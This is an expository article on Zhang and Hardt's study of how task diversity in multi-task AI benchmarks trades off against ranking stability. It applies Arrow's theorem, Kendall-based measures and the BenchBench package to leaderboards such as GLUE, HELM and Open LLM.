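# Zhang and Hardt on the trade-off between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks

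## Tasks as voters: how benchmarks rank models and where Arrow's theorem applies

The more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the more its overall ranking can shift under changes that should not matter. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) measured this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* on eighteen benchmarks: seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Both work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and they published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024.

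A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of examples with a rule for scoring answers. Researchers run competing models on it and publish the results as a leaderboard. With a single task, they only have to sort the models by score. But there is little agreement on which task to use. Language understanding alone has hundreds of benchmarks, and they rank the same models differently.

The usual way out is a multi-task benchmark, a suite that scores models on several tasks and combines the results into one ranking. GLUE, an early suite for language understanding, has nine tasks, among them judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BIG-Bench and HELM run to hundreds. HELM comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), where Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, began by classifying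 the possible uses of a language model and the qualities people might want from it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gave the reason for such breadth: a language model is a general-purpose tool, with uses from question answering to summarization to detecting toxic text, so no narrow test can stand for the whole. (HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.)

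A multi-task benchmark produces a table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Most readers want a single ranked list of models, so this section is about choosing the rule that turns the table into that list.

### Two ways to count the votes

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Each task's ranking of the models is its ballot, and the benchmark's rule for combining results is the voting system. The analogy is older than their paper. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) traces it back at least to 2012, when Eugster and colleagues treated benchmarking as a search for consensus among datasets, and lists several later projects that borrowed particular voting rules for leaderboards.

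Elections differ in what they ask of a voter, and benchmarks differ in the same way. A cardinal benchmark combines numerical scores, usually by averaging them. If sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on task j, and there are n tasks, then

average score of model i = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ) / n

and the leaderboard sorts the models by this number. BIG-Bench works this way.

An ordinal benchmark throws the scores away once they have put the models in order on each task, and combines only those orders. The usual rule is the mean win rate: the share of comparisons, over all tasks and rival models, in which a model ranks higher. With m models, and with rᵢₖ for the rank of model i on task k (1 is best),

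mean win rate of model i = (number of combinations of a rival j and a task k with rᵢₖ < rⱼₖ) / (m × n)

HELM ranks models this way, and so does HEIM, a related suite for image generators. A model has only m − 1 rivals, so under this formula even one that wins every comparison scores slightly less than 1. The divisor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

On a task without ties, a model in place r of m beats m − r others. Averaged over the tasks, this gives a mean win rate of 1 − (average rank)/m, so sorting by mean win rate is the same as sorting by average rank. This is the Borda count, a voting method in which each ballot gives points according to place. Gordienko and colleagues point out the same equivalence. It is useful because voting theorists have long studied the Borda count and know its weaknesses well.

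The two kinds of benchmark can easily rank the same models differently. Suppose model A leads model B by two points on each of four tasks, and B leads A by ten points on a fifth. B's average is 0.4 points higher, but A has the higher mean win rate because it wins four of the five tasks. The case for the ordinal ranking is that a point on one task may not be worth a point on another. If scores vary widely on the fifth task and little on the others, the average mostly reflects the fifth. Zhang and Hardt add that averaging can be a problem even when the scales match, since a point may be easier to gain on one task than on another, and the average then rewards progress on the easier task more.

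Ranks avoid that problem, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. A model's win rate, unlike its average score, also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

### Arrow's theorem in its benchmark version

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining ranked ballots can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild when taken alone. In the version that Zhang and Hardt give for benchmarks, no ordinal benchmark can satisfy all four of these at once:

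- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles the ranking by itself. A nine-task suite whose overall ranking always reproduced the order on its sentiment task would break this condition, and the other eight tasks would be decoration.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall. If GPT-4 beats Llama 2 on all sixteen tasks behind a HELM ranking, GPT-4 has to finish above Llama 2.
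- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the final order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two. Whether GPT-4 finishes above Claude 2 must not hinge on where the tasks place Mistral 7B, or on whether anyone entered Mistral 7B at all.
- Universality: with at least three tasks and three models, the rule has to produce a ranking for every logically possible combination of task rankings. If the coding tasks put the models in exactly the reverse of the order on the reading tasks, there must still be a leaderboard. (Gordienko and colleagues think this is too much to ask of a rule for benchmarks.)

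The definition of an ordinal benchmark implicitly adds a fifth requirement. The output must be a ranking, which may have ties but cannot contain a cycle in which x is above y, y above z and z above x. This excludes what may be the most natural rule, a majority vote among the tasks on each pair of models. Pairwise majority satisfies Pareto efficiency and IIA and has no dictator, but it produces a cycle for some combinations of rankings, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785.

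The benchmark version of IIA covers more than the classical one. In the classical condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, the candidates stay fixed and only the ballots vary. If each voter's ordering of x and y is the same in two sets of ballots, the overall ordering of x and y must also be the same in both. Tasks are odd voters under this condition because the same models on the same test come out in the same order, apart from noise. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised much the same objection to applying the theorem to moral values, whose ranking of a given set of options cannot change.

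Zhang and Hardt get the variety from the models instead. In their statement, x and y are positions in a list, different models can fill those positions, and the condition compares any two lists. The lists may differ in length, so the condition also covers the most important case in practice, adding a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it non-standard to treat the alternatives as labels in this way, though it grants that a theorem holds however its terms are interpreted. Arrow himself blurred the distinction between a change in preferences and a change in the alternatives when he motivated IIA with a candidate who dies after the polls close. On the natural reading of that example, no voter's preferences change and there is only one fewer candidate.

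The two readings are connected, because a rule that breaks the classical condition can also change the order of two models when others are added. For such a rule, there are two sets of rankings in which each task orders x and y the same way in both sets, but the rule's final order of x and y differs between them. If we treat the remaining models in the two sets as different models, we can merge everything into one leaderboard that keeps both sets of rankings intact. The order of x and y on the merged leaderboard must differ from their order on at least one of the original leaderboards, so adding the missing models to that leaderboard would change the order of x and y. For any rule that meets the other three conditions, there is therefore some combination of rankings where adding new models changes the order of existing ones.

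### Why one task ends up as dictator

The proof starts with a benchmark that satisfies Pareto efficiency, IIA and universality, and shows that it must have a dictator. It uses sets of tasks, called coalitions. A coalition is decisive over the ordered pair (x, y) if x finishes above y whenever every task in the coalition ranks x above y, however the other tasks rank them. It is weakly decisive over (x, y) if x finishes above y whenever every task in the coalition ranks x above y and every other task ranks y above x. A coalition that is decisive over all ordered pairs is called decisive.

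By the field expansion lemma, a coalition that is weakly decisive over a single pair is decisive over every pair. Let G be weakly decisive over (x, y), and pick a third model z. Universality requires the benchmark to produce a ranking when the tasks in G rank x above y and y above z, while the tasks outside G rank y above both x and z, with x and z in either order.

1. G is weakly decisive over (x, y), so x finishes above y.
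2. Every task ranks y above z, so by Pareto efficiency y finishes above z.
3. The final ranking has no cycles, so x finishes above z.

The tasks in G rank x above z, and the tasks outside G can order the two in any way. By IIA, the final order of x and z depends only on how the tasks order those two, so x finishes above z whenever the tasks in G rank x above z. G is therefore decisive over (x, z). (The paper's appendix misprints this conclusion as z above y and omits the word "weakly" from the definition the lemma needs.) Similarly, if the tasks in G rank z above x and x above y, while the outside tasks rank both z and y above x, then G is decisive over (z, y). Either model in the pair can thus be replaced with any other, and repeating these replacements shows that G is decisive over every ordered pair.

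The group contraction lemma then shrinks the coalition: any decisive coalition with two or more tasks contains a smaller one that is also decisive. Split the coalition into two non-empty parts, G1 and G2, and consider these rankings:

| Tasks | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| G1 | x, y, z |
| G2 | z, x, y |
| all other tasks | y, z, x |

Both parts of the coalition, G1 and G2, rank x above y, so x finishes above y. If x also finishes above z, then G1 is weakly decisive over (x, z), because only the tasks in G1 rank x above z. Field expansion then makes G1 decisive. Otherwise, z finishes level with x or above it, and therefore above y. Only the tasks in G2 rank z above y, so G2 is decisive by the same reasoning.

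Pareto efficiency makes the set of all tasks decisive. Repeatedly contracting that set to a smaller decisive one leaves a single task. That task is decisive over every pair of models, which non-dictatorship forbids.

This argument doesn't need a third task, since the last row of the table can be empty. The standard theorem, as Gordienko and colleagues state it, requires three alternatives but only two voters.

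### How a newcomer reorders two models it has nothing to do with

The mean win rate has no dictator and respects unanimity, so it must violate IIA if it always produces a ranking. Zhang and Hardt show this with an example of three models and nine tasks, to which they add a fourth model, L4, without changing the order of the first three on any task.

| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
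|---|---|---|
| 4 | L1, L2, L3 | L1, L2, L4, L3 |
| 3 | L2, L3, L1 | L2, L4, L3, L1 |
| 2 | L3, L1, L2 | L3, L1, L2, L4 |

The three rankings form the same cyclic pattern as in the group contraction lemma. A majority vote on each pair would fail because L1 beats L2 on six tasks, L2 beats L3 on seven, and L3 beats L1 on five.

Before L4 is added, L1 beats L2 on six tasks and L3 on four, for ten wins. L2 also has ten wins, three against L1 and seven against L3, and L3 has seven. The mean win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, so L1 and L2 tie for first place. Adding L4 gives L2 nine more wins, for a total of 19, but gives L1 only six more, for a total of 16. With four models the divisor is 36, so L2 now leads by 19/36 to 16/36.

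The paper prints 17/36 for L1, but the numerator should be 16. Six pairs of models on nine tasks make 54 comparisons, and the four models' wins add up to 54 only if L1 has 16 (16 + 19 + 9 + 10). With either number, L2 has moved ahead of L1 even though their order hasn't changed on any task.

This example only breaks a tie, but adding one more model can reverse the order of L1 and L2. If L5 ranks between L1 and L2 on the six tasks where L1 beats L2, and last on the other three, then L1 beats L5 on all nine tasks and L2 beats L5 on three. This puts L1 back ahead of L2, 25/45 to 22/45.

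Adding a model changes the difference in wins between two existing models only on tasks where it ranks between them. On each of those tasks, the higher-ranked of the two gains one win and the other gains none. If the new model ranks above both, neither gains a win, and if it ranks below both, each gains one. L4 ranks between L2 and L1 on three tasks, and L2 is ahead of L1 on all three, which gives L2 its lead of three wins.

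So if all tasks rank two models in the same order, adding other models can never reverse it, because each one that lands between the two on a task widens the lead. But if even one task ranks them the other way, adding enough models can, in principle, overturn a lead of any size. Each added model that falls between the two on that task, and outside them on every other task, reduces the lead by one win.

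This happens on real leaderboards too. Gordienko and colleagues took HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and treated accuracy, running time and output length as the voters within each subject. On high-school world history, they ranked fifteen of the most accurate models by average rank and then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all fifteen. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, and GPT-3.5, which had been fifth, passed it. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on running time but not GPT-3.5's. Gordienko and colleagues found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects. That rate is high, but more accurate models tend to be slower, so these metrics probably disagree more than the tasks in an ordinary suite do.

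### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem guarantees a failure for at least one combination of rankings. It doesn't establish how often such combinations occur on real leaderboards, or how far the models move when they do. A rule violates IIA whether it swaps two models near the bottom once in a thousand cases or reshuffles the top ten every month.

Arrow's theorem also does not apply to averages of scores. Zhang and Hardt acknowledge both limits, calling Arrow's result "neither quantitative, nor does it apply to cardinal systems". Adding a model does not change the other models' averages, so it cannot reorder them. The theorem does not apply to other rules that use more than ranks either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of voters who grade candidates. When the number of voters is odd, ranking the candidates by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's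 conditions, restated for grades.

This escape works only if a grade or a point means the same thing from one voter to the next. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that information about the strength of preferences does not avoid an impossibility result unless those strengths are comparable between people. Benchmarks face the same problem because a point on one task may not be worth a point on another, so changing the scale of one task can change which model has the higher average. In the earlier example with five tasks, B led A on average because of a ten-point lead on the fifth task. If a change of scale halves all the gaps on that task, B's lead there shrinks to five points, less than A's combined lead of eight on the other four. A then has the higher average, although the order of the models on every task is the same as before. To compare this kind of instability with the kind that adding new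 models causes, Zhang and Hardt built one measure of how much the tasks disagree and another of how much a ranking can change.

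## How diversity and sensitivity are defined and computed

Both measures are based on conditions in Arrow's theorem. Diversity is a proxy for universality. Sensitivity measures violations of a broader form of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) that also applies to averages of scores.

### Diversity as a stand-in for universality

In the benchmark version of the theorem, universality requires that every combination of task rankings can occur. Nobody can check this directly, because even three models and nine tasks allow 6⁹ combinations, about ten million. Zhang and Hardt instead measure how much the tasks disagree, and treat more disagreement as closer to universality. Their reason is that if every task in a suite is a copy of the same task, all tasks rank the models the same way, so nearly all combinations are impossible. Strongly correlated tasks come close to this case.

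Their measure is one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard statistic for agreement among judges. Write Rᵢ for the sum of model i's ranks over the n tasks, and R̄ for the mean of these rank sums over the m models. Then

diversity = 1 − 12 × [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (Rₘ − R̄)²] / (n² × (m³ − m))

When all tasks agree, the rank sums are n, 2n, 3n and so on. They cannot be more spread out than that, so the fraction equals 1 and diversity is 0. When the disagreements cancel out and every model has the same rank sum, diversity is 1. (The paper prints the total of the rank sums where the mean belongs. Taken literally, that would give the example below a diversity of −23.)

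In the earlier nine-task example, before the fourth model is added, the rank sums are 17, 17 and 20. Their mean is 18 and the squared deviations add up to 6, so diversity is 1 − 72/1944, or about 0.96.

Whether that diversity is high depends on the number of tasks. If a task orders m models at random, each model's rank has a variance of (m² − 1)/12. A model's rank sum over n independent tasks has n times that variance, so the expected total of squared deviations over all m models is n(m³ − m)/12. Substituting this into the formula gives random rankings an expected diversity of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.89 for nine tasks. The tasks in the example therefore disagree slightly more than random ones would.

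Diversity is hard to compare across suites of different sizes because its random baseline, 1 − 1/n for n tasks, rises with the number of tasks. BigCode, a code generation benchmark with three tasks, one per programming language, has a baseline of 0.67. HEIM's benchmark of automatically scored image aesthetics has sixty tasks and a baseline of 0.98. A diversity of 0.67 would therefore mean no overall agreement among tasks in BigCode but a fair amount in the HEIM benchmark. Dividing diversity by 1 − 1/n corrects for this, because the result is exactly one minus the average Spearman rank correlation between pairs of tasks. Zhang and Hardt use the uncorrected value.

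Diversity also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. If three weak models join the nine-task example and every task ranks them below the original three, in the same order, the rank sums become 17, 17, 20, 36, 45 and 54, and diversity falls from 0.96 to 0.11. The tasks still rank the original three as differently as before. A low value can therefore mean that the tasks test similar things, or only that the models differ so much in quality that almost any task would rank them the same way.

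A high diversity value also does not guarantee universality, because diversity is computed from the rankings in one table of results, while universality depends on all the rankings that could have occurred. For example, two tasks with exactly opposite rankings have a diversity of 1, but if their rankings always had to be opposite, most combinations of rankings would be impossible, just as they are with two copies of one task.

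### Two distances between rankings

Measuring sensitivity takes a distance between the overall ranking before a change and the one after it. Zhang and Hardt mainly use the Kendall distance (τ), the share of model pairs that two rankings put in opposite order:

τ = number of pairs in opposite order / (m(m − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ, as Zhang and Hardt use it, runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for a complete reversal. Elsewhere the term usually means a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree. Zhang and Hardt also report the maximum rank change (MRC), which is the largest number of places any one model moves, divided by m − 1.

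Kendall distance and MRC can differ a lot. If the last of ten models moves to first place and the others each drop by one, nine of the 45 pairs change order. The Kendall distance is only 0.2, but MRC is 1, its highest possible value. If the ten models instead swap places in neighbouring pairs, both measures are 0.11. Shuffling a leaderboard at random gives an average Kendall distance of 0.5 but an average MRC of about 0.9 with a hundred models, so an MRC of 0.5 indicates a much smaller change in ranking than a Kendall distance of 0.5.

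### Random labels as an irrelevant change

Zhang and Hardt restate IIA as independence of irrelevant changes, meaning that a change to the tasks should not alter the overall ranking if it preserves the models' relative performance. To test this on ordinal benchmarks, they add models. Adding models cannot reorder the existing models on a cardinal benchmark, because it does not affect their average scores. For cardinal benchmarks, they therefore use random label noise, which changes scores but not the order of the models on any task.

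Suppose we keep a share αⱼ of the labels in task j and replace the rest with random ones. On the relabelled examples every model does as well as chance, pⱼ, which is 1/2 for accuracy on a task with two possible answers. The expected score of model i becomes

new score of model i on task j = αⱼsᵢⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)pⱼ

The sensitivity of a cardinal benchmark is the largest Kendall distance between the original ranking and any ranking that such noise can produce, when the share αⱼ may differ between tasks. A lower limit, ε, keeps any αⱼ from reaching zero. Zhang and Hardt apply the formula to the table of published scores, without relabeling any examples. This works for accuracy but is only an approximation for measures such as F1, which aren't plain averages over examples.

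Take two models and two tasks with two possible answers each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original labels | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B, original labels | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| A, half of task 1 randomised | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| B, half of task 1 randomised | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

A still wins task 1 and B still wins task 2, but B now has the higher average. Without the noise, A leads by 0.20 on task 1 and B leads by 0.18 on task 2, so randomising just over a tenth of the labels in task 1 would be enough to put B ahead on average.

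### Noise as a change of weights

Subtracting one model's new total from another's shows what the noise does. The chance scores are the same for both models, so they cancel:

new total of A − new total of B = α₁(s_A1 − s_B1) + … + αₙ(s_An − s_Bn)

This is the difference between two weighted sums, with the α's as weights. Adding label noise to a task has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight. Consistent with this, Zhang and Hardt note that the chance scores don't affect the ranking, that multiplying all the α's by the same number changes nothing, and that randomising every label in a task amounts to leaving the task out. They don't describe sensitivity in terms of weights in the paper, although the option that returns the α's in their software, BenchBench, is called "return_weight". In effect, the sensitivity of a cardinal benchmark is how far reweighting its tasks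 can move its ranking.

Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions. If A beats B on every task, each term in the sum is positive, so B cannot come out ahead under any positive weights. If all the tasks in a suite rank the models in the same order, its diversity and sensitivity are both 0, whatever the scores. More generally, noise can reverse the order of a pair only if at least one task disagrees with the overall ranking of that pair.

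Disagreement between tasks also sets a lower bound on sensitivity. If ε is small enough, noise on all the other tasks can let a single task decide the ranking. For any two tasks, the overall ranking must differ from at least one task's ranking by at least half the Kendall distance between the two, and noise can change the overall ranking to match that task's. So with a small enough ε, a suite that contains two exactly opposed tasks has a sensitivity of at least 0.5.

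Zhang and Hardt set ε to 0.01, or lower if the spread of scores on one task is more than a hundred times that on another. With nine tasks and ε at 0.01, eight tasks together can weigh as little as 0.08 while the ninth weighs 1. On MMLU, if one subject weighs 1, the other 56 together still weigh at least 0.56, so it is harder for a single subject to dominate.

It is debatable whether reweighting is irrelevant. Zhang and Hardt's reason is that noise preserves the order of the models on every task, so a task with some random labels is equivalent to the original. But an average also depends on the size of each lead, which noise shrinks. Someone with good reasons for weighting the tasks equally could reply that B wins in the example because the test really changed. Judging by the algebra alone, I think the better argument for their measure is that few benchmark designers have such reasons. Test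 sets contain wrong labels, some more than others, and a plain average gives the noisier tasks less influence without anyone having decided that it should.

The result also depends on averaging raw scores. Suppose we first standardise the scores on each task by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Label noise shrinks all the gaps on a task by the same factor, so the average of the standardised scores has zero sensitivity to it, however diverse the suite. But the mean and standard deviation depend on which models are present, so adding a model can reorder the others. Multiplying each model's margins above chance avoids both problems. In the example, B leads by 0.056 to 0.040 before the noise and by 0.028 to 0.020 after it. However, under this rule a model that does no better than chance on one task gets zero overall.

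The definitions don't determine how large the effect is on real leaderboards. That depends on how many pairs of models change order from one task to another, how far each model leads on the tasks where it is ahead, and how many tasks the weight is divided among. Two suites with the same diversity can differ in all three.

### Added models as an irrelevant change

For an ordinal benchmark, Zhang and Hardt split the leaderboard in two. They rank the top 20% of models by mean win rate among themselves, then add some of the remaining 80% and look at the order of the top group again. Sensitivity is the largest Kendall distance that any choice of added models can produce. With wᵢⱼ for the share of tasks on which model i beats model j, the new mean win rate of a top model is

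new mean win rate of model i = (sum of wᵢⱼ over the top models and the added models) / (number of top models + number of added models)

(The printed formula lacks a bracket, which leaves the added models' part outside the division.)

The starting point is a ranking of only the top 20% of models. Adding all the remaining models would reproduce the published order. Zhang and Hardt chose the top 20% because most people care mainly about the best models. A sensitivity of zero doesn't prove that a benchmark satisfies IIA, because models further down might still change places, and so might the top ones if someone entered a model that isn't on the leaderboard.

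Adding models can widen some of the gaps between existing models on a task and leave others unchanged, while label noise shrinks every gap on a task by the same factor. Neither changes the order of the existing models on that task.

The definitions also explain part of the trade-off here. Mean win rate sorts models by their rank sums, and diversity depends only on the spread of those sums. When diversity is close to 1, the mean win rates are therefore nearly tied, and adding a few models can reverse their order. This link is only approximate, because Zhang and Hardt compute diversity from all the models but sensitivity from the top fifth.

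Low sensitivity is not enough to recommend a voting rule. A benchmark that copied one task's ranking would have zero sensitivity, but that task would be a dictator. Zhang and Hardt need to test only IIA because it is the condition that mean win rate fails. For other rules, they say one should also consider non-dictatorship and Pareto efficiency.

### How the search works

Finding the worst case exactly is hard. HELM's accuracy benchmark has 67 models, and setting aside the top 13 leaves 54 to add, which form about 18 quadrillion subsets. Noise levels can take any value in a range, so they can't all be listed. The usual tool for such problems is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments in whatever direction improves the result. But a small adjustment to the noise usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the Kendall distance doesn't show which direction to adjust it.

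Zhang and Hardt replace it with a smoother objective. For every pair in which model i originally ranked above model k, they compute

max(new score of i − new score of k, −λ)

and add up the results. The search tries to make this total as small as possible, which pushes each originally higher model below the lower one. The constant λ limits how much a pair can contribute once it has reversed. With λ at 0, the value for cardinal benchmarks, a reversed pair contributes nothing, and the search can only gain by working on pairs that are still in their original order. For ordinal benchmarks λ is 0.01 and mean win rates take the place of scores.

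The cardinal algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting number for each task.
2. Convert these numbers into weights, using a function that keeps the smallest weight from falling below ε times the largest.
3. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Otherwise the search could reduce the total by shrinking all the weights towards zero, without reversing anything.
4. Compute the new scores and the objective, and adjust the numbers slightly to lower it. Repeat from step 2, a thousand times in all.
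5. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, which means that at least one task keeps all its labels. Sort the models by their new scores and measure the distance from the original ranking.

The ordinal algorithm must decide whether to add each candidate model, but gradient descent can't optimize yes-or-no choices. The algorithm therefore gives each candidate a probability of being added. In each round, it draws a random set of candidates using these probabilities and computes the top models' new win rates. It then adjusts the probabilities as if the objective had depended on them directly, a shortcut known as the straight-through technique. After 100 rounds, it adds every candidate with a probability above one half and measures how much the top models' ranking has changed.

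Both algorithms give lower bounds on sensitivity. The noise levels or added models they find are a real example of an irrelevant change, so the true maximum is at least as large as the reported distance. It may be larger, because the search can miss the best solution and because the smoother objective adds up the remaining leads instead of counting reversals, so one large lead can outweigh ten tiny ones. The objective also targets reversed pairs rather than the longest move by a single model, so the reported MRC may be further below its maximum. A high reported value is therefore solid evidence of instability, but a low one could also reflect a poor search.

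### The BenchBench package

Social Foundations of Computation, Zhang and Hardt's department at the institute, released the code as a free Python package, *BenchBench*, on April 29, 2024. To analyse a benchmark, a user supplies a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, and a list of the task columns. The package has separate functions for cardinal and ordinal benchmarks. The diversity functions also return the largest MRC between any two tasks, and the sensitivity functions return both the Kendall distance and the MRC.

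Users can ask to see the irrelevant change that produced the result, either the weights or the added models. In the ordinal version, they can also choose which models to hold fixed instead of using the top 20%. By default, the cardinal version tries two forms of the smooth objective and keeps the better result, and the ordinal version runs for 1,000 rounds, ten times as many as in the paper. The BenchBench documentation says the trade-off holds "for all multi-task benchmarks", but experiments on eighteen benchmarks can't establish that.

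IBM's *BenchBench Package* is unrelated to BenchBench from Tübingen, despite the shared name. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) introduced IBM's tool in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* to check a new benchmark against established ones, so it compares whole benchmarks rather than the tasks within one. The name "benchbench" on the Python Package Index belongs to the Tübingen tool, and users install IBM's from its code repository.

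## What the experiments on eighteen benchmarks found

Zhang and Hardt computed diversity and sensitivity for public leaderboards that they had collected by May 2024, so the results cover the models of that time. The top group on HELM's accuracy benchmark, for example, included Llama 2, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5.

### Benchmarks that average scores

The seven cardinal benchmarks differ widely in size:

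| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | language understanding | 9 | 87 |
| SuperGLUE | harder language understanding | 8 | 28 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench | 27 | 107 |
| MTEB | text embeddings (numerical codes for what a text means) | 56 | 83 |
| MMLU | exam questions in academic subjects | 57 | 100 |
| Open LLM | reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness | 6 | 100 |
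| VTAB | image classification | 19 | 16 |

Open LLM is the first version of a leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran for openly available language models. Its six tasks, which *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) also used for evaluation, are grade-school science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and MMLU itself. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and Zhang and Hardt kept the top 100 to limit the influence of unreliable ones. They did the same for MMLU, using results from the same leaderboard. (The main text of the paper has MTEB in place of MMLU here, but MTEB has only 83 models.)

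They added three reference points:

- Constant is a single task with random scores for 100 models, copied 100 times. Its diversity and sensitivity are both 0.
- Random gives each of 100 models an independent random score on each of 100 tasks.
- ImageNet is an image recognition test with 1,000 classes. Zhang and Hardt split the classes at random into 20 groups of 50 and treated each group as a task for 112 models. The average over the groups equals the usual accuracy, so this is really one task cut into pieces.

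The label noise leaves at least 1% of each task's labels intact, except that this minimum is lower when one task's scores are spread far more widely than another's. Without this exception, the task with the wider spread could dominate the average even at the maximum noise.

Diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by Kendall distance and 0.77 when they used maximum rank change (MRC). They gave exact values for three of the benchmarks. The table lists these values, with MRC converted into places in the ranking, and adds the average rank correlation between tasks, which can be calculated from the diversity and the number of tasks.

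| | Diversity | Average correlation between tasks | Kendall distance | MRC | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 85 places out of 99 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 62 places out of 86 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 9 places out of 27 |

On Open LLM, label noise can reverse the order of about 2,700 of the 4,950 pairs of models. Shuffling the ranking at random would reverse slightly fewer on average.

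GLUE and SuperGLUE have almost the same Kendall distance but very different MRCs. One model with very uneven results across GLUE's tasks could by itself explain the difference in MRC. The two benchmarks are also a small exception to the paper's claim that more diversity "always" reduces stability, because SuperGLUE is less diverse than GLUE but slightly more sensitive by Kendall distance.

ImageNet had the second-lowest sensitivity, just above Constant. Zhang and Hardt take this as support for their 1% limit, since a respected benchmark stays stable even under that much noise. The support is weak because the twenty groups are random pieces of one test and the models rank almost identically on all of them, so reweighting the groups would change little under any limit. The result does show that the search doesn't turn small random differences between tasks into large shifts, but it doesn't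 show whether 1% is a sensible limit for tasks that disagree.

Raising the minimum share of labels that each task keeps is more informative. With a minimum of 10%, the MRC of the real benchmarks still ranges from 0.18 to 0.71. With a minimum of 50%, no task can weigh more than twice as much as another, and Open LLM has a Kendall distance of 0.13 and an MRC of 0.45. Noise can therefore reverse the order of about 640 pairs of models and move one model 45 places.

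Most of the reversals that produce Open LLM's value of 0.54 therefore occur only when some tasks get very little weight. But two sensible designers could easily give a task weights that differ by a factor of two, and that difference alone can move a model almost halfway down the list.

### Why Open LLM looks almost random

Open LLM has a diversity of 0.82, close to the value of about 0.83 expected from six tasks that rank the models at random. Taken at face value, this means that a model's rank on grade-school mathematics was almost useless for predicting its rank on science questions or common sense.

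Zhang and Hardt give two reasons for the contrast with GLUE and SuperGLUE. Open LLM's tasks are more varied, whereas GLUE's mostly involve classifying text or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Open LLM was also easier to enter, so its models are "more noisy". GLUE and SuperGLUE restrict entries, which makes outliers less likely.

MMLU partly tests these reasons. Its models come from the same leaderboard, and Zhang and Hardt cut that list to 100 too. Its diversity is still lower than Open LLM's, even though random rankings on 57 tasks would give 0.98, so easy entry can't be the whole explanation. Model rankings differ less across the subjects of one exam than across six separately designed tests.

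Keeping only the top 100 models probably contributed as well. Models near the top of a leaderboard have similar averages, and if two models have the same average, the one that does better on some tasks must do worse on others. If all models had identical averages across six tasks with equally spread scores, the average correlation between tasks would be −0.2. Cutting the list could therefore hide a strong positive correlation between tasks across the thousands of original entries.

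The Kendall distance also suggests that some of the tasks ranked the models in partly opposite orders. If the six tasks were unrelated, with normally distributed and equally spread scores, even giving one task all the weight would reverse only about 37% of pairs of models. Unequal spreads could bring this closer to half, but reaching 54% takes either luck or tasks that partly reverse the overall ranking.

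Studies of other sets of models found more agreement between benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reported a single general factor behind a group of benchmarks that includes HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU and GSM8K, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. With that factor taken into account, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA were negatively correlated.

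Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six tasks. Across all 4,576 models, every pair of tasks was positively correlated. In a subset of 188 models that over-represented well-known ones, six of the fifteen pairs had clearly negative correlations.

Sha and Zhao also sorted the models by overall score and, in successive groups of 500, estimated how many independent dimensions the scores varied along. A value of 1 means all tasks rank the models the same way. The estimate fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They think the strongest models differ more because their developers trained them for different things, such as reasoning or following instructions.

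This fits the idea that the top of a leaderboard looks more diverse, but it complicates the argument from selection. The upper-middle group also has similar averages, yet its diversity of 1.40 is below the 1.66 for the whole leaderboard. Finding out how much of Open LLM's 0.82 comes from the cut would require computing diversity for the full list.

### Benchmarks that rank by win rate

The eleven ordinal benchmarks are BigCode, three of HELM's eight rankings and seven of HEIM's ten. HELM and HEIM each have a separate ranking for every quality they cover, such as accuracy or fairness. Zhang and Hardt dropped rankings that had many missing scores, or in which the models scored so similarly that ties would be common. One of the seven HEIM rankings covers nudity. The other six cover how well images match their prompts, image quality and aesthetics, with one automatically scored ranking and one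 based on human ratings for each.
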